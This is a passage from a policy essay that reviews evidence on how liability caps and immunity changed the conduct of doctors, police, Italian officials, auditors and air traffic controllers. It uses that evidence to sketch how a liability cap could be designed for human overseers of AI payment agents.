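Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. The studies measured liability in various ways, including damage caps, insurance premiums and numbers of claims. Some studies appear in more than one row:

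| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Most studies found no sign that more liability meant better care. But counting studies gives small, imprecise ones the same weight as large ones, and a study that finds no link may have failed to detect a real one. Deaths are also a crude measure, since most medical mistakes don't kill anyone.

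Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability partly by claims or insurance costs. Bad care leads to more claims, so places with many claims may have worse doctors to begin with, which could hide any benefit of liability. Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem, but Sage and Underhill add that doctors often know little about their state's malpractice law or how it has changed. A cap is unlikely to make doctors careless or reassure them if they don't know about it.

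They also suggest that the threat of liability may weaken doctors' other reasons for doing good work, such as concern for their patients and pride in their skill. In Deffains and colleagues' game, by contrast, participants gave more weight to the group's earnings when they faced some liability. Doctors may already care so much about their patients that liability adds little.

In a newer review, Courtemanche and Garuccio covered more than 100 pieces of evidence, with funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps. They concluded that caps on non-economic damages usually reduce the use of medical services, except diagnostic tests and childbirth care, without making patients worse off. This fairly summarizes most of the studies, but some exceptions are worrying. Besides Zabinski and Black's results, the review includes a 2012 study by Cotet in which caps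 led to more deaths from medical or surgical complications. Much of this research also predates methods that correct for a bias in comparing states that changed their laws at different times.

The review also finds that caps sometimes attract doctors to a state. One study, by Pesko and colleagues, found that the number of doctors rose in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in those with a low risk. A cap might similarly help deployers recruit overseers for their most dangerous systems, which would improve oversight even if no overseer changed how she worked.

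### From doctors to AI overseers

American caps probably affect doctors mainly by reducing lawsuits. Malpractice lawyers usually take a share of what the patient wins, so they turn down more cases when awards are smaller. Frakes and Jena cite a study by Paik and colleagues in which claims fell by about 29% after states adopted caps, though other studies found smaller effects or none. Fewer claims would spare doctors stress and harm to their reputations, which insurance does not cover.

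Under a cap that protected only the payment reviewer, her firm would still owe the client the whole loss. The client would have just as much reason to sue, and its lawyers would still question her about what she did. The cap would therefore be less likely to reduce her defensive behaviour as much as the military's immunity seems to have reduced testing.

The increase in injuries is also less worrying for the overseer's clients, because American caps reduced what hospitals owed, whereas a cap for her alone would not reduce what her firm owed. Some states have patient compensation funds, which provide extra insurance above a doctor's own policy. These funds are closer to a cap that protects the individual while still letting the victim recover more than the capped amount, but Courtemanche and Garuccio report no results on how they affect care.

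Some evidence points against shielding the individual even when an organisation can pay. A patient injured by both a doctor and a hospital used to be able to collect the full damages from either of them. Many states changed this rule, so a defendant who was only partly at fault now often owes only part of the damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio count nine results on how this reform affected the quality of childbirth care, of which six show improvement and none shows harm. One explanation is that patients could no longer collect everything from the hospital, so more of the liability fell on the doctors whose care mattered most. The studies did not test that explanation directly, and other reforms in the same states may have contributed to the improvement.

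Doctors, like pilots, can lose their licences, and they usually meet the people they might harm. Capping their liability is therefore probably safer than capping that of the payment reviewer, who may also have no insurance. A radiologist who checks an AI system's findings is much more like the doctors in these studies than the payment reviewer is, but she has a new reason to be defensive, because jurors tend to blame radiologists who overrule a correct AI.

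None of these studies examined whether liability keeps people alert while they watch a reliable machine. They mostly measured choices, such as whether to order a scan, or injuries that could have had many causes. So they are better evidence about whether the payment reviewer would hold too many genuine payments than about whether she would notice the fraudulent one.

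## Did police officers, officials, auditors and air traffic staff change when they were shielded?

Officials who approve spending, auditors who check accounts and air traffic controllers who watch screens do work closer to overseeing an AI agent than most medicine is. Police officers mostly act rather than check, but Colorado has given them the kind of liability cap that a legislature might copy for overseers. The officer pays up to a small maximum, and the employer pays the rest.

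### Police officers who almost never pay

Colorado passed its law in June 2020, a few weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd. *Civil action for deprivation of rights*, a section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, lets people sue an officer personally for violating their rights under the state's constitution. The officer cannot rely on qualified immunity, a doctrine that defeats many similar claims under federal law. The employer must normally pay whatever the officer owes. But if the employer finds that the officer did not act on "a good faith and reasonable belief that the action was lawful", the officer must pay 5% of the judgment or settlement, or $25,000, whichever is less.

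A $100,000 settlement can therefore cost the officer at most $5,000, and a settlement above $500,000 at most $25,000. If the officer can't pay, the employer or its insurer must, so the victim loses nothing. An officer convicted of a crime for the same conduct can lose the employer's protection altogether, unless the employer helped cause the violation.

The wording of this penalty covers more than bad faith, although people often describe it as a penalty for acting in bad faith. An officer who sincerely but unreasonably believed that a search was lawful could also have to pay.

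The employer decides whether the officer's belief was reasonable, and it may not want to find against its own staff. In July 2020 Greenwood Village, a suburb of Denver, resolved that its officers would always count as having acted in good faith. The legislature responded by forbidding employers to decide this before they have completed a documented investigation. An employer that breaks the rule loses a year's money from a state police fund. Even so, officers may rarely have to pay, because payment depends on their own employer's finding.

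No published study seems to isolate the cap's effect on Colorado officers' conduct, and doing so would be hard. The same legislation required body cameras and restricted the use of force, and it took effect during a pandemic and mass protests. It also created a new way to sue officers while limiting what they could owe, and either change could have made them more careful or more hesitant.

The cap may not have lowered what officers expected to pay. UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz examined civil rights cases against officers from 44 of the largest American police agencies between 2006 and 2011. The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases* reports that officers paid $171,300 of the $735 million that victims recovered in 9,225 cases. Officers contributed in 0.41% of cases, according to Reason's *The Fear That Abolishing Qualified Immunity Would Expose Cops*. That is about 38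 cases, at an average of roughly $4,500 each. Employers paid nearly everything else, including awards that courts had meant to punish the officer.

American police officers have worked for years with something close to a full indemnity. Its effect is hard to measure because there are almost no officers without one to compare them with. Police misconduct is also hard to attribute to the indemnity, because officers who pay nothing can still face dismissal or prosecution, and departments vary greatly in how they train and discipline officers.

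In theory, an employer that pays for its officers' misconduct has a reason to supervise them better. This may fail in Minneapolis, according to LPE Project, a website on law and political economy. The city paid $45 million over police misconduct from 2003 to 2019, about $2.8 million a year, or 0.14% of its 2020 budget. The police department pays into the fund that covers these claims, but the city gives it the money to do so and makes up any shortfall. *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz, 2019) found that about half of the 100 agencies it studied contributed to the cost of claims. Some of them hardly noticed, because their governments compensated them. But some small agencies that contributed nothing came under heavy pressure from insurers, which could raise premiums or withdraw cover.

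A deployer could be in the same position as Minneapolis. If the payment firm charges fraud losses to a central budget, they won't fall on the manager who decides how many invoices the reviewer must check each day.

An indemnity that the employer can withdraw may also leave victims unpaid. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that some American cities threaten to stop paying for their officers, partly to bargain with victims. Schwartz told the outlet that the victims would suffer, since few officers could pay a large judgment themselves. Colorado's law largely prevents this by making the employer pay what the officer can't.

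### Italy's fear of signing

Italian officials can owe the state money for losses they cause. A special court with its own prosecutors, the Court of Auditors, hears these cases. Since 1996 officials have been liable only for intent or gross negligence, but they can owe far more than they earn. Italians call the result *paura della firma*, the fear of signing. Officials put off decisions, ask for opinions they don't need, or choose the procedure that leaves them the least to decide.

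Battini and Decarolis (2019) looked for this fear in public building and road projects. They measured the time between finishing a project's design and starting to award the contract, when officials may be doing nothing or collecting opinions to protect themselves. Across 16,537 projects, this took on average three times as long as planned. To test whether the Court of Auditors was partly responsible, they used changes in staffing at its regional offices, which affect how many rulings an office produces but should not directly slow down projects. Each additional ruling increased the overrun by about 1%.

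That effect is small, and the actual risk to officials seems to have been small too. Battini and Decarolis collected prices for almost 40,000 combinations of job and insurance policy. The typical premium for cover against gross negligence was about €300 a year. Raising the cover from €250,000 to €5 million only doubled the price, from just under €200 to almost €400, so insurers evidently did not expect to pay large sums often. The state recovered only about 12% of what the court ordered officials to pay, mainly because the officials did not have the money.

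Officials fear liability even though insuring against it costs €300 a year, and Battini and Decarolis attribute much of this fear to uncertainty. Rules on public contracts change nearly every year, and in a sample of about 70 cases the first ruling came on average 13 years after the contract. The court could already reduce what an official had to pay, but it decided this case by case, so nobody could know the amount beforehand. Battini and Decarolis therefore suggested a fixed maximum. On this argument, a cap helps partly by making the worst outcome predictable, even if the average official pays no less.

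They also point out that officials had much to fear from breaking a rule but almost nothing from being slow. SNA (2024), Italy's national school for public administrators, similarly argues that legal checks focus almost entirely on officials who abuse their power and overlook those who avoid using it. The payment reviewer faces a milder version of this if her firm investigates every fraud but never counts the genuine payments she delayed.

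*Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva* (Decarolis, 2020) surveyed 538 officials in charge of public contracts about defensive decisions. Given specific situations, between 10% and 20% of them chose the defensive option. Asked about their work in general, they described 30% to 50% of decisions as defensive. The lower figures are probably the better guide to conduct, because officials with complaints about the law may exaggerate how defensive their offices are. Many of those surveyed already had insurance, so fear of losing money was unlikely to be the only cause of defensive decisions.

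### A shield for signing but not for waiting

In July 2020 the government temporarily removed most of the liability because it wanted signing to be safer for officials than waiting. The change was extended several times and lasted until the end of 2025. During that period, an official who caused a loss by doing something was liable only if he had intended the loss, but one who caused a loss by failing to act was still liable for gross negligence.

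A case before Italy's Constitutional Court involved people whose job was much like the payment reviewer's. As the court recounts in *Sentenza 132/2024* (2024), prosecutors accused a cashier at a regional command of the carabinieri, Italy's military police, of taking about €2.4 million through 78 unauthorised cheques between 2010 and 2021. Each cheque needed a second signature. The prosecutors alleged that colleagues had signed "on trust" and that others had failed to check the accounts.

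Nine of the cheques dated from after the shield began. An officer would owe nothing for signing those nine, even if he had been grossly negligent, but a colleague who had only failed to check the records could still have to pay. The same rule would give the payment reviewer a reason to release payments quickly, since she could be liable for leaving them in the queue but not for approving them carelessly.

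The other 69 cheques matter at least as much because, if the allegations are true, officers countersigned them without proper checks while fully liable for gross negligence, and the thefts went on for a decade. Despite the threat of having to pay, the officers trusted a colleague they worked with every day, much as a reviewer comes to trust an agent that is nearly always right.

The Constitutional Court upheld the shield because it was temporary, covered actions but not omissions, and was meant to help the economy recover from the pandemic and get European recovery money spent on time. But the court ruled out making it permanent, reasoning that limiting liability to intentional harm would not discourage even extreme carelessness and would leave the public with nearly all the losses. It also accepted that no rule can avoid both too much deterrence and too little. Its suggested alternatives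 included a clearer definition of gross negligence, more insurance, and a cap on what an official pays, with the administration bearing the rest of the loss.

### A cap based on salary

Parliament adopted much of this in *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026). A grossly negligent official now pays at most 30% of the loss or twice their gross annual pay, whichever is lower. The limits do not apply to officials who intended the harm or illegally enriched themselves.

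Suppose a public employee did the payment reviewer's job for €36,000 a year and was grossly negligent:

| Loss | 30% of the loss | Twice her yearly pay | The most she owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €6,000 | €72,000 | €6,000 |
| €200,000 | €60,000 | €72,000 | €60,000 |
| €1,000,000 | €300,000 | €72,000 | €72,000 |

She owes a share of any loss up to €240,000, so stopping a run of bad payments early still saves her money. For larger losses, the rule works like a fixed cap.

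The law also defines gross negligence to include plainly breaking the applicable rules and asserting a fact that the case documents clearly disprove. Following the prevailing court decisions or the opinion of a competent authority does not count as gross negligence. In serious cases, the court can suspend an official from managing public money for six months to three years. Anyone who takes a job managing public money must first buy insurance against gross negligence. Officials who delay projects under the European recovery plan by more than 10% can be fined between €150 and two years' pay.

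Health workers have had a similar cap since the Gelli-Bianco law of 2017. When a public hospital has compensated a patient, the Court of Auditors can make a grossly negligent doctor or nurse repay up to three times their gross yearly pay per incident. That cap has no 30% limit, so a nurse who earns €36,000 a year could owe up to €108,000. The court's prosecutors object that it is unclear how the two laws apply together.

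### Did Italian officials work faster or less carefully?

Public tenders sped up after the 2020 decree. ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority, compared 2018–2020 with 2021–2022 and found that tenders became shorter in Italy, France, Germany and Spain, but much more so in Italy. ANAC does not attribute this to the shield. The same decree set deadlines for awarding contracts and made officials liable for missing them. It also let more contracts go through simplified procedures, which are faster whoever is liable. Italian officials may have moved faster because signing had become less risky for them, because delay had become riskier, or because they had fewer steps to complete.

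There is no comparable measure of carelessness. The prosecutors' annual report, *Cerimonia di inaugurazione dell'anno giudiziario 2026* (2026), records 48,505 complaints about losses of public money in 2025, up from 36,909 the year before. The shield cannot easily explain this sudden 31% rise, because it had already been in force for more than four years. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how carefully officials worked, since prosecutors closed about 43,000 complaints in 2025, many without an investigation.

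The 2026 cap is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. The prosecutors call it a bad law, mainly because they find it obscure and inconsistent with existing procedures. A legal commentary, *Alla Corte costituzionale la responsabilità amministrativo contabile ridimensionata*, asks whether the cap deters officials too little. Compulsory insurance adds to that concern. If an insurer pays the €60,000 for a grossly negligent official, the cap mostly protects the insurer, and the official's reasons to be careful are her premium, her career and the threat of suspension.

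### Auditors who lost or gained protection

Of the four groups, auditors have the job most like the payment reviewer's. They check accounts that somebody else prepared and sign an opinion on them. Most accounts are broadly right, the client is in a hurry, and a missed fraud can cost billions. However, auditors are much better paid than the payment reviewer and can examine whatever documents they want.

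German law caps what an auditor owes the audited company for each compulsory audit. The limits depend on the kind of company and on how careless the auditor was:

| Audited company | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with securities on a regulated market | €16 million | No limit |
| Other banks and insurers | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other companies | €1.5 million | €12 million |

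The cap does not apply to an auditor who acts with intent. It covers both the audit firm and the people who work on the audit, so the audited company bears any loss above the cap. A junior auditor could never pay €16 million, and she is in a similar position to the ship's mate who shares the owner's limit.

These figures date from 2021. The previous limits were €4 million for listed companies and €1 million for others, even when the auditor was grossly negligent. Parliament raised them after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing from its accounts, which the audit firm EY had approved for years. The low cap may not have caused that failure, since large audit firms in countries without a cap have also missed frauds. It is hard to tell whether the higher limits have improved German audits, because the same reform strengthened supervision and made companies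 change their auditors more often.

Changes in the legal form of audit firms provide better evidence. In a traditional partnership, each partner can lose everything she owns because of a colleague's mistake. Since 2001, British audit firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets from claims against the firm. The firm itself remains liable, and a partner who was personally negligent might still face a personal claim, as the surveyor did in *Merrett v Babb*.

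Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, found no evidence that British firms did worse audits after their partners gained this protection. The firms did not lose market share or charge lower fees, as they might have if clients had valued their work less. But they took on a riskier mix of clients, with more publicly traded companies.

Larger firms and those most exposed to lawsuits were more likely to change their legal form, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their audits. Audits could also have got worse without leaving evidence, since outsiders seldom learn how good an audit was. Still, the results make sense together. Partners who no longer risked their homes accepted clients they might once have refused, while the firm's own liability, its reputation and its regulators gave them reasons to keep auditing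 properly.

That change could be good or bad, depending on the clients. Risky companies need audits too, so some of the earlier refusals were probably defensive. But a firm could also take on clients it ought to refuse. In an audit partnership, the people who sign the opinions also own the business. The payment reviewer doesn't choose her firm's clients, so a cap that protected only her would be less likely to change which clients the firm accepts.

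Muzatko and colleagues (2004) found that companies had to sell new shares at a larger discount after the big American audit firms became limited liability partnerships in 1994, which limited their partners' personal liability. Investors may have expected less careful audits, or they may have realised that there would be less money to claim if something went wrong.

### The opposite change in China

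China instead increased the liability of audit firms' owners. Most of its large audit firms were limited companies, whose owners could lose only what they had invested. From 2010 the government required these firms to become partnerships in which a partner who causes a loss intentionally or through gross negligence has unlimited liability. The new form is also called a limited liability partnership in English, although the British form of that name reduced partners' liability.

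*Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour* (He, Pan and Tian) found that auditors became more likely to issue modified opinions after the change. Auditors issue a modified opinion when they are not satisfied with a company's accounts, and companies dislike receiving one. Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) had already found that Chinese auditors with unlimited liability issued more modified opinions than those with limited liability.

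This is the clearest sign in any of the four groups that protecting people from personal liability may make them less strict. It is surprising because Chinese investors rarely sued auditors in those years. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that liquidators in Hong Kong also rarely sue individual partners of an audit firm. Auditors may therefore have been responding to a threat that was seldom carried out, as Italian officials seem to have done.

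Some of the extra warnings may have been defensive, as with the payments that the reviewer holds, and we would need to know how many were justified. The conversion also coincided with mergers among Chinese audit firms and closer government scrutiny, both of which could have made auditors stricter.

The British and Chinese results conflict less than they seem to. British partners gained protection mainly from their colleagues' mistakes, while Chinese partners became liable for their own. Liability for one's own mistakes affects how carefully a person works much more directly. Chinese firms were also less likely to have insurance, so a partner's own wealth mattered more. A cap on what the payment reviewer owes for her own carelessness is closer to the protection China removed than to the protection Britain introduced.

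### Controllers who report their own mistakes

Aviation protects its staff in another way. In 2000 the head of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association explained on national television that controllers were not reporting when aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. Parliament changed the law in 2001. Controllers now have to report such incidents, but if they do so within 72 hours, nobody can prosecute or discipline them on the basis of the report. The authorities must keep the report confidential, and anyone who discloses it can be punished. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

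Naviair, the Danish air traffic control organisation, received 980 reports in the first year. The famous comparison with the 15 received the year before is misleading, because those 15 seem to have covered only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Reports of losses of separation rose to between 40 and 50 a year. Controllers are unlikely to have become three times as careless within a year, so most of the increase probably consisted of incidents that they would previously have kept to themselves.

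The opposite seems to have happened in the Netherlands, where incident reports from air traffic controllers reportedly fell by about half after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Neither country's experience is a controlled experiment, but both suggest that the threat of punishment discourages reporting.

Many countries now have some protection of this kind, always with limits. A 2014 European regulation restricts punishing staff for unintentional mistakes they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report to a system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the case involved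 a crime or an accident, or the authorities have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

These schemes protect people from punishment rather than limiting damages, and only if they report their mistakes in time. A liability cap, by contrast, applies to an overseer whether or not she reports hers.

### Did more reports mean fewer accidents?

Fatal accidents in commercial aviation became much rarer as these schemes spread, but airlines also installed systems that warn pilots about other aircraft and the ground, and engines and training improved. Denmark has so few accidents involving air traffic control that comparing the years before and after 2001 would reveal nothing. Reports can help only if someone reads them and fixes the problem, so the number of reports doesn't measure safety.

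A rise in recorded errors after staff are shielded can easily be misread. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a protected reporting programme for its air traffic controllers in 2008. Recorded errors in which controllers let aircraft get too close rose from 1,234 in the 2009 financial year to 1,887 in 2010, an increase of 53%. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting, but in 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that this was only part of the cause. Recorded errors had also risen by 39% at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, where software had been detecting such errors automatically for years, so controllers' willingness to report could not account for much of that increase.

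The inspector general did not show that the protection had made controllers careless. The new controllers replacing many who had retired, for example, may have made more mistakes. But without the automatic detection, people could have mistaken a real rise in errors for more honest reporting.

Suppose the payment reviewer realises that she released a fraudulent payment three hours ago. If she tells her manager at once, the bank may still be able to stop the money, and her colleagues can look for other payments to the same account. If she expects to lose her job or her savings, she may say nothing and hope that nobody connects the loss with her. A cap would remove only part of that fear, and the controllers' experience suggests that fear of punishment is enough to keep people quiet.

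### Refusals, concealment and care

The four groups received such different kinds of protection that ranking them would make little sense. The evidence on each kind of conduct is also very uneven:

| Group | What the protection did | Refusals, delay or concealment | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado police officers | Capped their share at 5% or $25,000 | Nobody seems to have isolated an effect | Nobody seems to have isolated an effect |
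| Italian officials | Removed liability for careless acts from 2020 to 2025 | Tenders sped up, perhaps because of new deadlines | No good measure |
| British auditors | Protected partners' personal assets | Firms took on riskier clients | No sign of worse audits |
| Chinese auditors | Capped liability until the reform that began in 2010 | Fewer warnings under the cap, some of which may have been defensive | Possibly less strict under the cap |
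| Danish controllers | Barred punishment for mistakes reported in time | Many more reports | No good measure |

Protection reduced concealment most clearly among the Danish air traffic controllers. Their law directly addressed what they feared and gave them something in return for speaking up. A cap on damages would do neither for an overseer who mainly fears dismissal.

The evidence that protection reduces refusals and delay is weaker. It is mainly that British audit firms accepted riskier clients when shielded, and that court rulings had a slight effect on Italian building projects.

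The Chinese results are a reason to take seriously the danger that a cap will make overseers careless, especially those who would lose real money without one. These results concern experienced professionals deciding whether to object to accounts they had already examined. The Italian officers who allegedly signed cheques on trust, by contrast, had stopped examining what they signed. Full liability for gross negligence did not prevent that, and nothing in the record of any of these groups indicates that a higher maximum would have.

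## If overseers had a cap, how should it be built?

Suppose the payment reviewer carelessly releases a fraudulent payment and a client loses $1,000,000. She earns $40,000 a year, and a court could take no more than $30,000 from her. Her firm's insurance pays whatever the firm owes above the first $100,000. A legislature could leave her fully liable, cap what she owes at a fixed $20,000, or cap it at three months' pay ($10,000). It could also make her immune unless she was grossly negligent, or make her completely immune and put all the liability on the firm.

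### Dividing the $1,000,000

The table assumes that she was careless but not grossly negligent, and that the firm keeps whatever it recovers from her. In the last column the firm isn't liable, so its insurer pays nothing either.

| Rule | Reviewer pays | Firm pays | Insurer pays | Client loses | Client loses if the firm isn't liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability | $30,000 | $70,000 | $900,000 | Nothing | $970,000 |
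| Fixed cap of $20,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | Nothing | $980,000 |
| Cap of three months' pay | $10,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 | Nothing | $990,000 |
| Immunity except for gross negligence | Nothing | $100,000 | $900,000 | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Full immunity, all liability on the firm | Nothing | $100,000 | $900,000 | Nothing | Cannot happen under this rule |

The amount the client recovers depends almost entirely on whether the firm is liable. If the firm is liable, the client gets everything back under every rule, but otherwise the client loses at least 97% of the money, even when the reviewer's liability is unlimited.

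In England, a firm is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a wrong, so a statute declaring that overseers can't be negligent might accidentally deprive the client of that claim against the firm. It would be safer to limit what the overseer pays while still treating the negligence as a wrong. The limit would also have to apply when the firm or its insurer tries to recover money from the overseer.

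### Would she still be careful?

In the earlier calculations, the reviewer is careful if carelessness puts at least $20,000 of her money at risk, assuming that she must pay for every fraud a careless reviewer lets through. If she pays only for frauds that care would have prevented, the figure is $40,000. Measured against those thresholds, most of the rules fail:

| Rule | The most she can lose | Enough if she pays for every loss? | Enough if she pays only for preventable losses? |
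|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability | $30,000 | Yes | No |
| Fixed cap of $20,000 | $20,000 | Only just | No |
| Cap of three months' pay | $10,000 | No | No |
| Immunity except for gross negligence | Nothing for ordinary carelessness | No | No |
| Full immunity | Nothing | No | No |

Immunity except for gross negligence would still discourage the worst conduct. Suppose the reviewer raises the yearly chance of a fraud getting through to 10% by releasing the whole queue unread. With $30,000 at risk, her expected loss would be $3,000 a year, so she would probably glance at each invoice. But she would have no financial reason to do the further checks that distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one.

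But she can also lose her job. Suppose dismissal would cost her $50,000 in earnings, and the firm dismisses anyone who releases a fraudulent payment, however careful they were. Carelessness raises the yearly chance of that from 1% to 2%, which costs her

0.01 × $50,000 = $500

This is more than the $400 a year at which she values the effort of careful review, so she is careful under all five rules, even full immunity. If she also owes up to $10,000 in damages for preventable losses, a dismissal that costs her $30,000 is enough to make her careful.

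The economist Schlicht (1985) noted in *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device* that dismissal works as a threat only if it leaves the worker worse off, and that varies a good deal. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) found in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* that American workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost no earnings on average if they found new work almost immediately, but had large and lasting losses if they were jobless for a long time. According to IZA World of Labor's *Job loss is not always a disaster but for some it is*, a few catastrophic cases account for much of the average loss when firms close. A reviewer dismissed for a costly mistake might do worse than these workers, who were not at fault. Even so, if the average loss were $50,000, many reviewers could still expect to find another job within weeks, and the cap may decide whether those reviewers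 have any money at stake.

The firm also has to know whose mistake it was. Polinsky and Shavell point out that employees may conceal what they did, or work in teams where nobody can tell who was responsible. If the firm traces only half the frauds to the right reviewer, the threat of dismissal amounts to $250 a year for her, which is no longer enough to keep her careful. Recording who released each payment would largely solve this.

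Dismissing reviewers after every fraud makes them too cautious. If holding a payment costs a reviewer $5 in trouble and releasing a fraudulent one costs her a $50,000 job, she will hold any payment with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent, whereas the best cut-off in the earlier example was about 1 in 100. The firm would do better to discipline reviewers for skipping checks, whether or not a fraud got through.

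### How much should she owe?

A fixed cap is simple, but how heavily it falls on people depends on what they earn. The reviewer would need six months to earn $20,000, while a radiologist who makes $400,000 a year would need less than three weeks. Inflation also erodes a fixed amount, as it has with the British pilot's £1,000 cap. A cap based on pay avoids both problems.

Poland has a cap of this kind for employees in general. The law firm Dudkowiak explains that under Article 119 of the Labour Code, an employee who unintentionally causes the employer a loss owes the amount of that loss, up to three months' pay. An employee who intended the damage can owe all of it, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025). When an employee unintentionally harms an outsider in the course of work, the outsider claims compensation from the employer, which can then seek recourse against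 the employee. The victim's compensation therefore doesn't depend on what the employee owns.

A cap of three months' pay wouldn't keep the payment reviewer careful unless her job were also at risk. A cap of six months' pay would meet the $20,000 threshold. A cap of a year's pay would equal the $40,000 threshold, but she has only $30,000, which is nine months' pay. For her, any cap above that would differ from unlimited liability only in how much debt she would be left with.

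The reviewer should also owe less when the loss is smaller, so that stopping the agent early saves her money. Italy does this by limiting what officials owe to a share of the loss as well as a multiple of their pay. If the reviewer owed 5% of the loss, up to six months' pay of $20,000, she would reach the maximum at a loss of $400,000. If she stopped a run of bad payments at $100,000, she would owe $5,000 instead of $20,000. A single cap should cover all the payments that result from one mistake.

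### What should cost her the cap?

An overseer who helps a fraudster should lose the cap, and nearly every existing limit has an exception for intentional harm. Whether gross negligence should also remove the cap is less clear. After a $1,000,000 loss, the client's lawyers have a strong incentive to call the reviewer's conduct grossly negligent, and a judge who knows about the loss may think the warning signs were obvious. If the reviewer had stopped concentrating after thousands of correct proposals, the lapse might look inexcusable in court even though psychologists could have predicted it. An exception for gross negligence would therefore make the cap least certain after large losses, when overseers most need it.

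The shipping convention's Article 4 test, which requires intent or knowing recklessness, leaves courts less room for hindsight. But it might also protect a reviewer who released a day's payments unread without thinking about what could happen. One compromise is a higher cap for gross negligence, as German law has for many auditors. The reviewer might owe up to six months' pay for ordinary negligence and a year's pay for gross negligence, and lose the cap only for intent or knowing recklessness.

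Lawmakers could also list the conduct that forfeits protection. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), which is Part 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, does this for the person in charge of a self-driving car. For example, she loses immunity from prosecution if she deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to. These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law, but they illustrate rules that a person can understand before anything goes wrong.

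A similar list for the payment reviewer might include switching off fraud alerts, letting a colleague use her login, and hiding a bad payment after discovering it. No list could cover everything, so the exception for knowing recklessness would still be needed, but she would no longer have to guess what conduct a court might later call gross.

### What must the firm give her first?

If a firm doesn't give its reviewer enough time, training and power to stop the agent, she should owe nothing and the firm should bear the whole loss. Many people would want the cap to depend on these conditions, but if only reviewers with good employers got it, someone whose firm gave her 29 seconds per invoice would face unlimited liability because her employer had behaved badly. Since the firm holds the records, it should have to prove that it met the conditions.

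Whether the overseer had enough time is the easiest condition to verify, because a court can compare the length of her queue with the time a proper check takes, whatever the firm's written policy.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, Htin proposes requiring overseers to train for AI failures. A hospital would have to run simulations in which its diagnostic AI is wrong, much as US railway rules require training on the limits of automated train control. The payment firm could run simulations with forged invoices and misleading explanations from the agent.

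Power to stop the agent is harder to guarantee. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act's oversight rules for assuming that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically possible. If the reviewer's stop button blocks new payments but can't recall the last 300, she has no control over those 300. Social pressure can also keep her from using the button. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Spatola argues that government agencies using AI should ensure that people can override a system in practice as well as on paper, and should test whether they still notice errors after relying on it for a long time. A firm could meet this condition by running regular drills and recording how managers responded when reviewers stopped the agent.

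### May someone else pay the capped amount?

If insurance paid the full $20,000 cap, the reviewer would have no money at stake unless the insurer charged careless people more. Making her pay the first $5,000 herself wouldn't help much. Even if she had to pay that amount for every loss, carelessness would cost her an expected $100 a year, far less than the $400 that careful review costs her.

Polinsky and Shavell would nevertheless let employees buy insurance or accept an indemnity from their employers, provided that the employee's and the firm's liability together equal the full harm. The firm then has good reason to weigh the reviewer's peace of mind against the extra frauds it might have to pay for. Covering her is reasonable if the firm monitors her work closely, but unwise if the threat of damages is her main reason to be careful. A ban on insurance therefore seems unnecessary while the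 firm remains fully liable.

The client's compensation depends on the firm's own insurance. Germany already requires the keepers of driverless vehicles to insure their technical supervisors (Library of Congress, 2021). A similar duty on deployers would protect clients if a firm collapsed after a large loss, and the overseer wouldn't have to arrange the insurance.

### Reporting mistakes and stopping the agent

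A reviewer who discovers that she has released a bad payment should benefit from reporting it quickly. The law could halve what she owes if she reports the mistake within a day of finding it, and forbid the firm from dismissing her because of the report, as Danish law does for air traffic controllers.

The discount would slightly weaken her reason to be careful. If she expected to report half of her mistakes in time, she would owe three-quarters of the cap on average, so the cap needed to keep her careful when she must pay for every loss would rise from $20,000 to about $27,000. The discount still seems worthwhile when an agent may be sending more money to the same account. The discount should not apply to a reviewer who reports only after the client has complained.

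Overseers also need protection when they stop an agent and nothing turns out to be wrong. Htin describes social workers who use algorithms to help decide child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates. A reviewer who halts the payment agent for an afternoon could similarly cost clients a lot in late deliveries.

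The overseer should owe nothing for stopping a payment if she had a reasonable suspicion at the time. But her manager should still be able to ask for her reason, because never having to explain would encourage her to hold payments whenever she felt nervous. The cap should also treat approvals and delays alike, unlike Italy's temporary shield.

### Moving responsibility to developers and deployers

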